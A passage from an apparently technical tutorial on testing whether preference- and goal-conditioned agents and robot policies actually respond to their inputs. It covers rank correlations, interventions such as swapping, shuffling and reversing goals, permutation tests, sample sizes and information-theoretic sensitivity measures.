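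An agent that ignores its weights also produces a sequence that never falls, and the pseudocode gives a score of 1 when all the values are equal. The benchmark runs policies without randomness, so such an agent would reach the same allocation every time and get a perfect Ordering Score. It would also get a perfect score on the benchmark's other new measure, the proportion of solutions that no other solution dominates, because identical solutions don't dominate one another.

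A high hypervolume can rule out this explanation. On the simplest problem, preference-conditioned PPO had an Ordering Score of 1.000 and reached 100 per cent of the ideal hypervolume, which a single allocation could not achieve. The scores on harder problems are less conclusive. Envelope Q-learning had an Ordering Score of 0.922 on Problem 1c, but only 6.5 per cent of the ideal hypervolume in all five seeds. One objective in that problem can stay at zero over many allocations, so part of the 0.922 may come from sweeps in which nothing changed. The plain network's high scores on the largest problems could have the same cause, although most of its solutions were dominated by others, so they did vary to some extent. Counting the constant sweeps would show how much they contributed to these scores.

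Other researchers treat constant values differently. De las Heras Molins and colleagues omit the correlation. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, which tests automatic measures of how well a generated image matches its prompt, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) set it to 0, reasoning that a measure that gives every image the same score shows no relationship to the number of errors. Huang and colleagues' Rank Accuracy counts a tied pair as wrong, so an agent with constant returns gets 0, the same as one that reverses every preference.

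*LEMUR* uses tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that accounts for ties. Tau-b is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by √(pairs not tied in weight × pairs not tied in return). Of the delivery robot's 55 pairs, 40 are concordant, none are discordant and 15 are tied in return, so tau-b is 40 / √(55 × 40) = 0.85.

| Response to a rising weight | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b | Rank Accuracy | Ordering Score |
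|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect delivery robot | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1 |
| No response, identical returns | undefined | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| No response, noisy returns | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Complete reversal, no ties | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The convention for scoring an objective that the agent doesn't respond to matters most when researchers average over objectives. Suppose an agent has correlations of 0.8 on two objectives and does not respond at all on the third. With correlations rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its average is 0.90 if the tester leaves out the third objective, 0.77 if the tester treats it as a correlation of 0 (0.5 on the new scale), and 0.93 if the tester gives it a score of 1. Leaving the objective out or scoring it 1 gives the agent a better average than a weak positive response would. It is clearer to write "no response" for that objective and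 give no average.

### Reversed objectives inside an average

An average can also hide a reversal, as it does for the Snake agent, which would get 0.52 on the scale from 0 to 1. Even a high average can hide one. The score of 0.82 on Problem 6c, which has five objectives, could come from four perfect correlations and one of −0.8, since these average 0.64, which rescales to 0.82. If the fifth objective were safety, a user who raised its weight would usually get less of it.

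### Noise and plateaus

Noise in the average returns pushes a correlation towards zero. An agent's true returns might rise steadily with the weight and have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the settings, while its single-episode returns at one setting have a standard deviation of 1. The expected correlation is then about 0.2 with four episodes per setting, 0.75 with 128, and 0.98 with 2,048. Comparing two agents' correlations is therefore fair only if their average returns are about equally precise.

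A low correlation may mean that the agent responds weakly, that it responds erratically, or that the tester ran too few episodes. Running the same setting several times helps to separate these explanations. If the averages from repeated runs differ as much as the averages from different weights, the sweep is too noisy to detect a response, and more episodes may reveal one.

Many agents respond over part of the weight range and then stop. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that some objectives levelled off past a certain weight. In Huang and colleagues' first set of experiments, the humanoid's energy reward had reached about the same level under all four training methods by a weight of 0.4. On such a plateau, the order of the returns depends on chance. If slight noise breaks the ties in the perfect delivery robot's returns, expected rho drops from 0.94 to 0.89 and expected tau from 0.85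 to 0.73.

The correlation doesn't show where the plateau is, which is often what the operator most needs to know. If a robot's safety setting only has an effect between 0 and 0.4, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 near a school doesn't make the robot any safer. A plot of return against weight, with an error bar at each setting, shows the plateau. It can also show a return that rises and then falls, in which case the correlation may be near zero even though the agent responds strongly.

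### When one weight does the work of several

With two objectives, the second weight is always 1 minus the first, so it gives the agent no extra information. The second correlation is often redundant too. If no return vector in the sweep dominates another, a setting with a higher return on the first objective must have a lower return on the second. The two return rankings are then in opposite order and the two correlations are equal, as they are for agents A and C. In such a case, a correlation of 0.95 on both objectives is no stronger evidence than 0.95 on one.

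The correlations can differ when some vectors dominate others. An agent that improves on both objectives as the first weight rises has a correlation of 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second. This is a good reason to report both correlations, though they shouldn't be counted as independent successes.

A similar problem arises with three objectives. Suppose an agent ignores its second and third weights, and that as its first weight rises, its first return rises and the other two fall. Because the weights sum to 1, the first weight is usually low when the second or third is high, so the second and third returns still tend to rise with their own weights. For uniformly random weights, this agent has a correlation of 1 on the first objective and about 0.47 on each of the others.

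The correlation of 0.520 for avoiding death in MOBA could have arisen even if the agent never used the weight on avoiding death. An agent that took fewer risks whenever the weight on gaining experience was low would still die less often when the weight on avoiding death was high. To test this, one can hold the weight on experience at 0.4 and move the remaining 0.6 in steps from towers to avoiding death. If the number of deaths stays the same, the agent is not using those two weights separately.

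### The size of the response

Suppose an agent's returns at five rising weights are 0.800, 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804. Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau, Rank Accuracy and the Ordering Score are all 1, even though no user would notice the difference between these returns. Running more episodes makes this problem worse, because with enough of them even a tiny response comes out in perfect order.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores size and recommend reading it beside hypervolume. Hypervolume is a poor substitute for a measure of size because it also rises with general skill. Saxon and colleagues handle the same problem better by reporting three quantities separately: whether a measure puts images in the right order, how little the scores for different numbers of errors overlap (separation), and how far apart the average scores are. In their results, a simple measure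 called ALIGNScore did worse on order than one of the more elaborate measures (73.9 against 79.0 out of 100) but better on separation (92.8 against 84.2).

Huang and colleagues measure size with Self-PRR, the average slope of an objective's return as its own weight rises. If the settings are evenly spaced, all the middle terms in the average cancel:

Self-PRR = (return at the last setting − return at the first) / (last weight − first weight)

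The weights ran from 0.05 to 0.95, so the slopes of 0.454 and 0.232 for the two humanoid training methods correspond to total changes of about 0.41 and 0.21 on a normalised scale. Self-PRR uses only the two ends of the sweep, so a return that dips sharply in the middle can have the same Self-PRR as one that rises smoothly. A dip lowers Rank Accuracy, so the two measures complement each other.

A slope on a normalised scale still doesn't show whether the agent could have responded more. For that, the tester can train a specialist for each objective and use the specialists' returns as the yardstick:

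Range share = (agent's return at the highest weight − its return at the lowest) / (specialist's return on its own objective − lowest return on that objective among the other specialists)

Suppose the specialist for the first objective earns 0.95 on that objective and the specialist for the second earns 0.15 on it, so the available range is 0.8. The agent that moved from 0.800 to 0.804 used 0.5 per cent of this range, while agent A, which moved from 0.2 to 0.9, used 88 per cent. Agent B's range share is 0 and agent C's is −88 per cent. The range share therefore gives a usable answer even where Spearman's rho is undefined.

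The difference in return between the two end settings is a better measure than the difference between the highest and lowest returns in the sweep. With 30 settings, chance alone makes the highest and lowest average returns of an agent that ignores its input differ by about four standard errors, while the difference between its two end settings averages zero. Because the range share depends on only two settings, it is worth running extra episodes at those two.

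If the specialists trained badly, a moderately responsive agent can have a range share above 100 per cent. If the objectives hardly conflict, as may be true in MOBA, the specialists' returns will be close together, and dividing by their near-zero difference makes the share meaningless. The tester should then report the change in return, in units that a user understands, alongside the small range available.

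## Changing the input while everything else stays fixed

Suppose a delivery company's logs show that its robots drove more slowly whenever the safety weight was high. The weight may have slowed them, but operators raise it near schools, where crowds slow a robot whatever its settings, so a robot that ignored the weight could produce the same logs. To find out whether the weight has an effect, a tester can start one robot several times in the same simulated street, with the same people walking past, and change only the weight.

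### Why the tester has to set the input

In what statisticians call an intervention, the tester sets one variable, here the input, and holds everything else constant. If the behaviour then changes, the input caused the change. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a model that writes out its thoughts before making decisions such as where to turn. The researchers overwrote the written thoughts but kept the images, instructions and parameters the same, so they could attribute any change in the decision to the text.

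An ordinary success rate doesn't show that an agent responds to its goal input if the agent could have inferred the goal from the scene. A preference sweep is a better test because the tester chooses the weights, but the runs usually differ in their random events too, so an agent's returns at two weights can differ by chance. Starting both runs from the same state with the same random seeds removes much of this chance variation.

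In a fully repeatable simulator, an input-blind agent produces exactly the same episode twice, so a single different action shows that the input has some effect. Repeatability is worth checking. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) did so with a version of its robot model that bypassed the goal. Swapping the goal changed nothing in any of 14,080 pairs, which ruled out numerical drift as an explanation for the changes in the ordinary model. Some robot models generate their movements from random noise, which must also be the same in both runs, as it is in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026).

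The environment and the policy should draw from separate random-number generators. If they share one, an extra draw by the policy changes the random numbers the environment receives from then on. Two runs with different inputs will still diverge after their first different action, but that divergence is part of the input's effect.

A tester also has to check whether the agent can get the same information from another source. The camera may show a marker at the target, or the observation may include the distance to it, and an agent can keep following these after the tester changes the goal input. Lee (2026), in *How Force Enters Matters*, studied a robot arm that lifts cases of battery cells by suction and must stop pressing before the force reaches 15 newtons. Force is an observation rather than a command, but it can be tested the same way. One version of the policy received both the raw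 force readings and a short summary computed from them, but responded to force only through the raw readings. A tester who changed only the summary would have wrongly concluded that this policy ignored force.

### Swapping in another valid input

The simplest intervention is to replace the input with another that the agent could have received in training. If the agent's behaviour changes, the tester can't easily attribute the change to an unfamiliar input.

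An agent's actions can change without serving the new goal, so measuring the size of the change is not enough. *ManipScope* (2026) also measures whether a robot's commands favour the new target over the old one. Changing the whole instruction altered the joint commands by 0.096 radians, or about 5.5 degrees, and shifted the balance of distances by 2.5 millimetres towards the new target. Replacing only an internal signal altered the commands by 0.030 radians, but the shift was 0.56 millimetres, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. The signal clearly affected the actions, but the experiment did not establish that it moved them towards the new target.

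A swap can also make a good agent look unresponsive. The perfect delivery robot drives moderately at speed weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so a tester who compared only those two weights would see no response. It is better to compare inputs that call for clearly different behaviour, which for preferences are usually near the ends of the range.

An agent's response to one swapped value is weak evidence of how it will respond to others. Lee took a force reading from the moment of first contact and inserted it into moments when the arm was still descending. The original policy and a redesigned one responded almost equally, cutting their commanded descent by 1.63 and 1.57 millimetres per frame. Lee then scaled the reading up from 8 to 12 newtons, beyond most of the readings in the training demonstrations. The original policy's response shrank from 1.41 to 1.12 millimetres, while the redesigned policy's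 grew from 1.20 to 4.40, enough to make the arm retreat. On the real robot, the original policy pressed past the limit in every trial, while the redesigned one always stopped by itself. The ordinary test score, which measures error in imitating the demonstrations, had not distinguished the two policies.

### Shuffling inputs across episodes

Shuffling extends the swap to a whole set of episodes. The tester randomly reassigns the inputs among the episodes and scores each episode on its original goal. The agent still receives familiar inputs in their usual proportions, and the drop in the average score measures how much the correct input contributed to performance.

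A random shuffle leaves one input in its original place on average, however many there are. With ten different goals, this makes the expected drop a tenth too small. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) avoids the problem in a similar control by using a derangement, a reordering in which no input keeps its original place. Repeated goals need extra care, because even a derangement can give an episode an identical goal from another episode.

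Shuffling can also produce impossible requests, such as an instruction to pick up a cup in a scene without one. The agent may then fail because the instruction doesn't fit the scene. It's safer to shuffle only among episodes in which every input is possible.

To check the test itself, Lee trained one policy on shuffled force summaries, which came from other examples and so carried no information about the current force. When Lee later changed the summary, this policy's response stayed at zero. If it had responded, the test would have been measuring something other than learned use of the force information.

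### Reversing the direction to the goal

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest tests of whether an agent uses its goal. An encoder, trained on paths the agent has taken, maps the current position and the goal to two points in a 64-dimensional space. The policy receives the direction from one point to the other and the distance between them, rather than the goal's coordinates. In a maze, the learned direction can reflect the route around a wall that blocks the straight line to the goal.

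After training, the researchers changed the direction and kept the encoder, distance, starting conditions and scoring the same. The test robot, which could push itself forwards and turn but not move sideways, had to get around a U-shaped maze. The researchers ran three trained policies on 42 start-goal pairs with four initial headings each, for a total of 504 cases. The robots succeeded in 45.8 per cent of cases with the learned direction and 0.2 per cent with the direction reversed, or 231 cases and one case if each ran once.

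A policy that ignored its input would have scored the same both times, so these policies depend on the direction. It's less certain that they went the opposite way. Places in the maze fill only a small part of the 64-dimensional space, so the reverse of a real direction may not point to any place. Some of the failures could therefore come from an unfamiliar input.

In three further conditions, the researchers gave the policy the direction to a wrong goal, a direction at right angles to the correct one, and a direction of zero. Success fell substantially in all three, though the paper presents these results only in a bar chart. The wrong-goal condition is the most informative because the encoder produces such directions in normal use, although the policy still received the distance to the original goal. The zero direction is the least informative. It normally occurs only when the distance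 is also zero, so the policy received a combination it could not have encountered in training.

In all these conditions, the paper reports how often the robot reaches the original goal. To show that a user can steer the robot, a tester would also change both the direction and the distance to match the substituted goal and count how often the robot reaches it.

Swaminathan and colleagues repeated the reversal on a task in which a robot pushes a puck to a target. They used three policies and 128 groups of four cases, with the robot approaching from a different side in each of the four. Success fell from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the robot still touched the puck frequently. Reversing the direction therefore left the robot able to move and find the puck. Measuring something that should survive the intervention, such as contact, helps to distinguish a loss of direction from a general breakdown.

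They also tested a change that should make little difference. In a simpler maze, they replaced the goal with the midpoint of the shortest route to it and compared the agent's next action with the one it had chosen for the goal. The average cosine similarity was 0.789, compared with −0.072 for points just as far away but off the route. An agent that reacted erratically to every change of input would have failed this test, though it might have passed the reversal.

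With two objectives, a tester can reverse preferences by exchanging the weights, so that 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.8. The new weights are as valid as the old ones. This test works well for detecting an agent that responds backwards. Agent C from the earlier illustration reverses every preference, so exchanging the weights would raise its realised utility from 0.40 to 0.76. Exchanging equal weights changes nothing and so adds no evidence. With three or more objectives there is no single reversal, so the tester has to choose which weights to exchange.

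### Blanking the input

A tester can replace the goal with zeros, an empty instruction or another value that carries no information. If the agent performs just as well, it didn't need the input in that test. If it performs worse, the reason may only be that the blank value was unfamiliar, as was probably the case for π0.

*DeRail* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT still grasped the correct object when researchers intervened on the instruction. When they intervened on the camera images instead, its gripper kept drifting to the right without any recognisable purpose. The drift shows that the robot depends on its images, but not how it uses them.

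Preference weights have no natural blank value. Setting every weight to zero gives the agent an input it never saw in training, because the training weights sum to 1. Equal weights are valid, but they specify a balance between the objectives, so the agent still has a preference to follow. For text, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* took its replacement thoughts from the model's own earlier outputs, which keeps the wording familiar. A developer can also blank the input in a small share of training episodes, so that the agent has already seen blanks before the test.

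### Switching in the middle of an episode

An operator who turns up the safety setting as the robot approaches a school needs the change to take effect while the robot is moving. Tests that set the input before the first step and then leave it fixed don't cover this.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed their Tetris agent's preference weights halfway through a 1,000-step game, which lasted about a minute. The weights went from 0.5 each on quick drops and clearing several lines to 1 on rotation. After a short lag, which they attribute to the network's memory, the agent began to rotate pieces more often. They present this single game as an illustration and don't measure the lag.

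A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of time passing. The board at step 600 differs from the board at step 400, and may require more rotation under any weights. The tester can instead play the same game twice with the same seeds and switch the weights at step 500 in only one of them. The games are identical until then, so any later difference comes from the switch. The lag is the number of steps after the switch until the agent rotates pieces as often as it does in games played entirely under the new weights. Clearing the network's memory at the switch would test whether that memory causes the lag, although the network wasn't trained with an empty memory in mid-game.

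Switching back to the original weights is another way to rule out drift, because a gradual change over the episode would not reverse when they return. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) changed the preference weight on a walking humanoid's forward speed twice in each trial and reported smooth transitions without instability.

A sudden change in the preference weights can itself disrupt an agent's behaviour. Namura and colleagues trained a second network to adjust the weights while their four-legged robot walks. To avoid unstable switching, they made this network update the weights less often than the policy acts, and penalised large jumps. If a robot stumbles after a switch, the tester can move the weights gradually to the same final values. If the robot no longer stumbles, the sudden jump probably caused the problem, rather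 than the new preference.

The timing of the switch also matters. *Heed* (2026) changed a robot's instruction at different points, each set as a fraction of the original task's usual duration.

| Time of switch | Episodes | Completed only the new task | Completed the old task, then the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of the usual time | 1,080 | 40 (3.7%) | 20 (1.9%) |
| 0.7 of the usual time | 1,080 | 12 (1.1%) | 24 (2.2%) |

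When the switch came after a tenth of the usual time, the robot completed only the new task in 123 of 360 episodes (34 per cent). Testing switches only at the start would greatly overestimate how well the robot responds to a user who changes their mind halfway through.

Such failures don't prove that the robot ignored the new instruction, because its arm may have been in a position from which it had never learned to begin the new task. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* accounts for this by using successful runs of the new task that start in a compatible state. It estimates from them how much the robot's next movements should change, then compares that with how much they do change. If the movements change little when a large change was both necessary and possible, that is good evidence that the new instruction had little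 influence.

### Scoring every command against every preference

The earlier table for the four delivery addresses had a row for each command and a column for each possible destination. A tester can build a similar table for preferences, with a row for each set of weights given to the agent and a column for each set used to score it. If the agent produces the return vector v(w′) when given weights w′, its score for a user with weights w is w · v(w′). A sweep over five settings therefore gives 25 scores with no extra runs.

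The table below shows this for agent A, which follows its weights. The headings give the weight on the first objective, and scores in bold are for users who entered their own weights.

| Weight given to the agent | Scored at 0 | Scored at 0.25 | Scored at 0.5 | Scored at 0.75 | Scored at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.900** | 0.725 | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | **0.700** | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
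| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | **0.600** | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 | **0.700** | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.550 | 0.725 | **0.900** |

Each column shows what one user would get from every possible command. A user with a weight of 0.25 gets 0.700 by entering 0.25 but 0.725 by entering 0, so even this well-behaved agent has a small fault. The same happens for a user with a weight of 0.75.

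The matched-minus-shuffled difference summarises the table in one number:

D = average over w of w · v(w) − average over w and w′ of w · v(w′)

Agent A's bold scores average 0.76 and all 25 of its scores average 0.58, so its D is 0.18. Agent B ignores its weights and scores 0.80 in every cell, so its D is 0. Agent C's matched scores average 0.40 and its whole table averages 0.58, so its D is −0.18. Agent B has the highest realised utility of the three, but agent A has the highest D.

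This calculation extends Modirshanechi and colleagues' goal sensitivity from goals to preferences by replacing success at a goal with the weighted return. D also equals the covariance part of realised utility, so general skill does not affect it. If better hardware added 0.3 to every return that agent A earns, D would still be 0.18.

The average over w and w′ includes pairs where the two are equal. Excluding these pairs multiplies D by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of settings, and raises agent A's figure to 0.225. Either version is acceptable if the tester says which one they used. D also grows with the scale of the returns and the range of weights, so the tester can compare two agents only by using the same scale and settings for both. Because D is a total over objectives, it can hide a reversal in one of them, so the tester should also report the covariance for each objective. For agent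 A, this is 0.09 on both objectives.

### From the difference to a permutation test

A positive D can arise by chance, which the tester can check with the permutation test used for rank correlations. The tester reassigns the return vectors to the weights in every possible order, and the one-sided p-value is the share of orders that give a D at least as large as the observed one. Each return vector must stay intact, because splitting it would create behaviours the agent never showed.

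Of the 120 possible orders of five weights, agent A's real order gives a higher D than any other, so its p-value is 1/120, or 0.008, the smallest this test can produce with five settings. If A's first two behaviours were swapped, three orders, including the real one, would give a D at least as high as the real order's, and the p-value would be 0.025. Agent B has the same D in every order, so its p-value is 1. Agent C's p-value is also 1, because no order gives a lower D than its real one. To detect reversals as well, a tester can calculate a second p-value from the low end of the distribution and double the smaller of the two.

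With 30 settings, there are too many orders to list, so the tester draws perhaps 9,999 at random and adds the real order to them.

The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the weights had no effect, any return vector would have been equally likely to occur at any setting. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses a related permutation test on language models, points out that equal averages do not guarantee exchangeability. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes at some weights and ten at others breaks the assumption, since averages from ten episodes are more likely to be extreme. Running the weights in rising order while a battery drains also breaks it.

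If the tester ran all five weights from each of many start states, a more sensitive test is to reorder the five results separately within each start state, then average D over the states. With 20 start states there are so many possible arrangements that the p-value can be far below 1/120. But this test supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose training has matched an agent's five distinct behaviours to the weights haphazardly. D will be positive by luck in about half of such agents, and with enough start states the test will detect this reliably. The agent's returns do depend on its input at those five settings, but a sixth setting could go either way. Reordering the five averages guards better against mistaking a lucky match for a general one, because it tests whether the match is better than a haphazard one would be.

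### How many runs to do

The number of runs depends on the smallest response that would matter to a user. Call that δ, and suppose that the tester compares two inputs from n start states, with the same seeds for both. Then

n ≈ 16 (1 − r) σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the return between runs at one setting, and r is the correlation between the two returns from the same start state. This n gives roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5 per cent level. If the delivery robot's speed return has a standard deviation of 2 and the tester cares about changes of 0.5, the test needs 256 start states when the two returns are uncorrelated and 64 when their correlation is 0.75. A pilot with about 20 start states gives rough estimates of σ and r.

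*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows this saving in an economic simulation and notes that pairing has no benefit when the outcomes are uncorrelated. The correlation is usually highest when the input has little effect, because the two runs are then nearly identical. Pairing therefore helps most with weak responses, which are the hardest to detect.

When the outcome is success or failure, only the start states where the two inputs led to different outcomes help measure the difference between them. An exact McNemar test checks whether these cases split more unevenly than coin tosses would. *Heed* used it to compare two versions of a policy on the same placements of objects. Their outcomes differed on 13 placements, split eight to five, which gives a p-value of 0.58. With fewer than six differing outcomes, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05, even if all of them favor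 the same side. Reversing the direction in the U-shaped maze turned at least 230 successes into failures.

A claim that an agent never follows some command needs more runs than people tend to expect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that zero successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 36.9 per cent. By the same formula, that limit falls below 5 per cent only after 72 runs without a success.

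Running more episodes doesn't make up for having too few trained agents. The 504 cases in the maze came from three policies, so they are much stronger evidence about those policies than about the training method. Episodes that share an agent or a scene also tend to have similar results, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) edited what a model took an agent to believe and measured the effect on the model's predictions of the agent's goal. The p-value over 206 episodes was 0.0001, but it rose to 0.052 after accounting for clusters of related episodes.

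The tester should use the budget to test more start states when the claim is about one agent that a company is about to deploy, but to train more agents when the claim is about a training method. In the second case, each agent counts as a single result. If the input has no effect on average and positive and negative results are equally likely, three agents will all respond in the intended direction one time in eight, and five agents one time in 32.

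## Measuring sensitivity inside the policy

The tests so far all require the agent to run episodes, often hundreds of them. A tester with access to the policy network can run a narrower test without running new episodes, measuring how much the choice of action in a fixed situation changes when the conditioning input changes. For the delivery robot, the tester takes observations saved from earlier runs, feeds each one to the network with a safety weight of 0.2 and again with 0.8, and compares the outputs.

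### Comparing two action distributions

Many policies output a probability distribution over actions rather than a single action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution π is from another, π′:

KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ over actions a of π(a) ln [π(a) / π′(a)]

It is measured in nats, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Its value can depend on the order of the distributions, so Mousa and colleagues, who use it in training their walking robot, average the values from both orders.

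Robot policies often output a Gaussian distribution for each motor, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If σ is the same under both inputs, the order doesn't matter, and the divergence for one motor is

KL = (μ − μ′)² / (2σ²)

With several independent motors, the tester adds up their divergences. Suppose the delivery robot's mean commanded speed is 1.5 metres per second at the low safety weight and 1.2 at the high one. The divergence is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 0.3, but 4.5 nats if it is 0.1, even though the robot slows down by the same amount. The change in the mean action is therefore worth reporting as well, in physical units. For a deterministic policy, that change is the only usable measure, because any difference in the action makes the divergence infinite.

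A test can miss part of an agent's response if the agent has memory. The network in Mousa and colleagues' robot receives the preference weights both where it chooses the action and in an encoder that summarises the last ten steps. Their training term changes the preference weights only where the network chooses the action and leaves the summary as it was. A tester who copied that calculation would miss any response that passes through the summary, so testers should also recompute the summary with the new weights.

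### Mutual information between action and goal

With many possible goals, a tester can compare the policy under each goal with the policy averaged over all of them. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, call this average the base policy:

π₀(a | s) = Σ over goals g of p(g) π(a | s, g)

I(A; G | S) = average over goals and states of KL(π(· | s, g) ‖ π₀(· | s))

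The second quantity is the mutual information between action and goal, given the state. It measures how much an observer who knows the state learns about the goal by seeing the action. To estimate it, Strouse and colleagues draw a goal, run the policy, compute the divergence at each step, and average over steps and episodes. A tester who has saved states can compute the divergence on those instead of running the policy.

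*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of each arm. Suppose the goals are equally likely and the agent turns the correct way at the junction 90 per cent of the time. The base policy turns each way half the time, so the information at the junction is 0.9 ln (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37 nats, out of a possible ln 2 = 0.69. In the corridor leading to the junction, the agent goes forward for either goal, so the information is 0. If nine of every ten saved states come from the corridor, the average is only 0.037 nats.

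A perfect agent would average 0.069 on the same states, so a low average doesn't indicate a fault. Goyal and colleagues trained agents to use as little goal information as they could without losing much reward. After training in two-room mazes, such an agent solved nearly all mazes with ten small rooms, while an ordinary goal-conditioned agent solved fewer than half. Plotting the information for each state is more useful than averaging it, because the plot shows where the agent uses its goal.

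Mutual information also doesn't show whether the agent responds in the correct direction. An agent that turns the wrong way 90 per cent of the time gets the same 0.37 nats as one that turns the correct way 90 per cent of the time. The contribution of a single action is ln [π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s)], which Lian and colleagues use as the basis of their training method for robots. When the goal is on the left, the agent that usually turns the correct way has a contribution of 0.59 for a left turn and −1.61 for a right turn. A tester who knows which action is correct can detect a reversal by checking whether that action's contribution is negative.

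Mutual information calculated from logs can be close to zero even for a responsive agent, because the agent's state may already reveal its goal. In ordinary runs, an agent in the left arm nearly always has the left-hand goal, so an observer learns almost nothing more about the goal from its next action, even if the agent would turn round at once on receiving the other goal. Trying every goal that is possible from each saved state, whatever goal the agent had when it got there, avoids this problem.

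Strouse and colleagues also define a version that uses states instead of actions, I(S; G). It measures how much an observer can learn about the agent's goal from where the agent is, and estimating it requires running the agent under each goal. This version is closer than the action version to the goal sensitivity of Modirshanechi and colleagues, which concerns where the agent ends up.

### The gradient of the action

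A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving the rate at which one component of the action changes as one component of the input changes. Standard machine-learning software computes it from the network. If the delivery robot's mean speed is μ = 1.6 − 0.5w, where w is the safety weight, its Jacobian J with respect to w is −0.5, so raising the weight by 0.1 lowers its mean speed by 0.05 metres per second.

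For a Gaussian policy with fixed σ, the Jacobian also determines the Fisher information, F, which measures how quickly the whole action distribution changes with the input:

1. The logarithm of the probability density of action a is −(a − μ)² / (2σ²) plus a constant.
2. Its slope with respect to the input is (a − μ)J / σ².
3. The Fisher information is the average square of that slope. Since the average of (a − μ)² is σ², F = J² / σ².

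With several inputs and motors, F becomes the matrix JᵀJ / σ², and its diagonal entries add up to the sum of all the squared slopes divided by σ². For a small change δ in a single input, the KL divergence is approximately ½Fδ². With σ = 0.3, the robot's F is 0.25 / 0.09 = 2.78, and a change of 0.6 gives ½ × 2.78 × 0.36 = 0.5 nats. This matches the earlier result exactly because the speed changes linearly with the input.

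Real policies are rarely so regular. The perfect delivery robot from earlier sections changes how it drives only when the weight on speed crosses 0.375 or 0.625. Its Jacobian is zero at every other weight, so a tester who relied on the Jacobian would conclude that the robot ignores its preferences. Comparing the outputs at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 avoids this mistake.

A Jacobian also depends on units. If the safety weight ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same robot would have a Jacobian 100 times smaller. Preference weights must sum to 1, so with three objectives a tester can sensibly measure the slope along the direction (1, −½, −½), which raises the first weight and lowers the others equally. The policy's output has no slope with respect to written instructions, because words are discrete. A tester can differentiate with respect to the numbers that encode the words, but a small change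 in those numbers may not correspond to any sentence.

### Distant training goals and nearby test goals

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, October 2026) used Jacobians to study how agents come to neglect their goals. The agents learn from recorded behaviour with hindsight relabelling, and the designer must choose how far ahead in the recording to look for the substitute goal. An agent that must reach distant goals needs to see some in training, but if it still fails to reach them, the cause could be the difficulty of the task or a weak response to the goal.

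To separate these explanations, the researchers added a perfect planner, or oracle, at test time. It gave the policy a series of nearby subgoals, each a fixed number of steps ahead on the best route. The tasks and the distance to each subgoal stayed the same, and only the training goals varied. In one set of experiments, the researchers gradually shifted the training goals towards more distant states. In another, they drew goals evenly up to a maximum distance and raised that maximum. In a third, they replaced 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the goals with unrelated states from the data.

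Agents trained by behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded action, became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as their training goals grew more distant. Reinforcement-learning agents, which also estimate how much each action helps to reach the goal, declined less, by an amount that depended on the training objective and the type of policy. Some agents did well with a mixture that included distant goals but favoured near ones, so distance alone didn't determine the damage. Unrelated goals harmed every algorithm.

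### Why distant goals say less about the next action

Suppose a demonstrator moves three cubes to their places in random order, and an agent has to learn which cube to pick up first. If the relabelled goal is the state after one move, it identifies the first cube and so provides ln 3 = 1.10 nats of information about it. The state after two moves leaves two candidates, so it provides ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 nats. The state after all three moves provides no information about the first cube, because all six orders lead to it.

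Zhou, Dong and Kao prove a general version. Let A be the action taken in state S, X a later state, and Y a state later still. If the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state, then anyone who knows S and X learns nothing more about A from Y. It follows that

I(A; X | S) − I(A; Y | S) = I(A; X | S, Y) ≥ 0

More distant goals therefore never carry more information about the action than nearer ones, and they carry strictly less when different first actions lead through different states X to the same Y. This happens when there are several ways to do a task, as with the cubes, and when the recorded agent makes a mistake and later corrects it.

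The proof applies only when the recorded behaviour depends on the current state alone. It doesn't cover recordings of a courier who takes the left or right corridor depending on the final address, when both corridors lead into the same hall. The final address then indicates which corridor the courier took, even though reaching the hall doesn't.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how far training can move a policy away from goal-blind behaviour:

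average of TV(π*, β)² ≤ average of Δ² / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

Here β is the recorded behaviour in each state, regardless of goal, and π* is the policy that training is meant to produce. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values of the available actions, and a larger α reduces the gap's effect on training.

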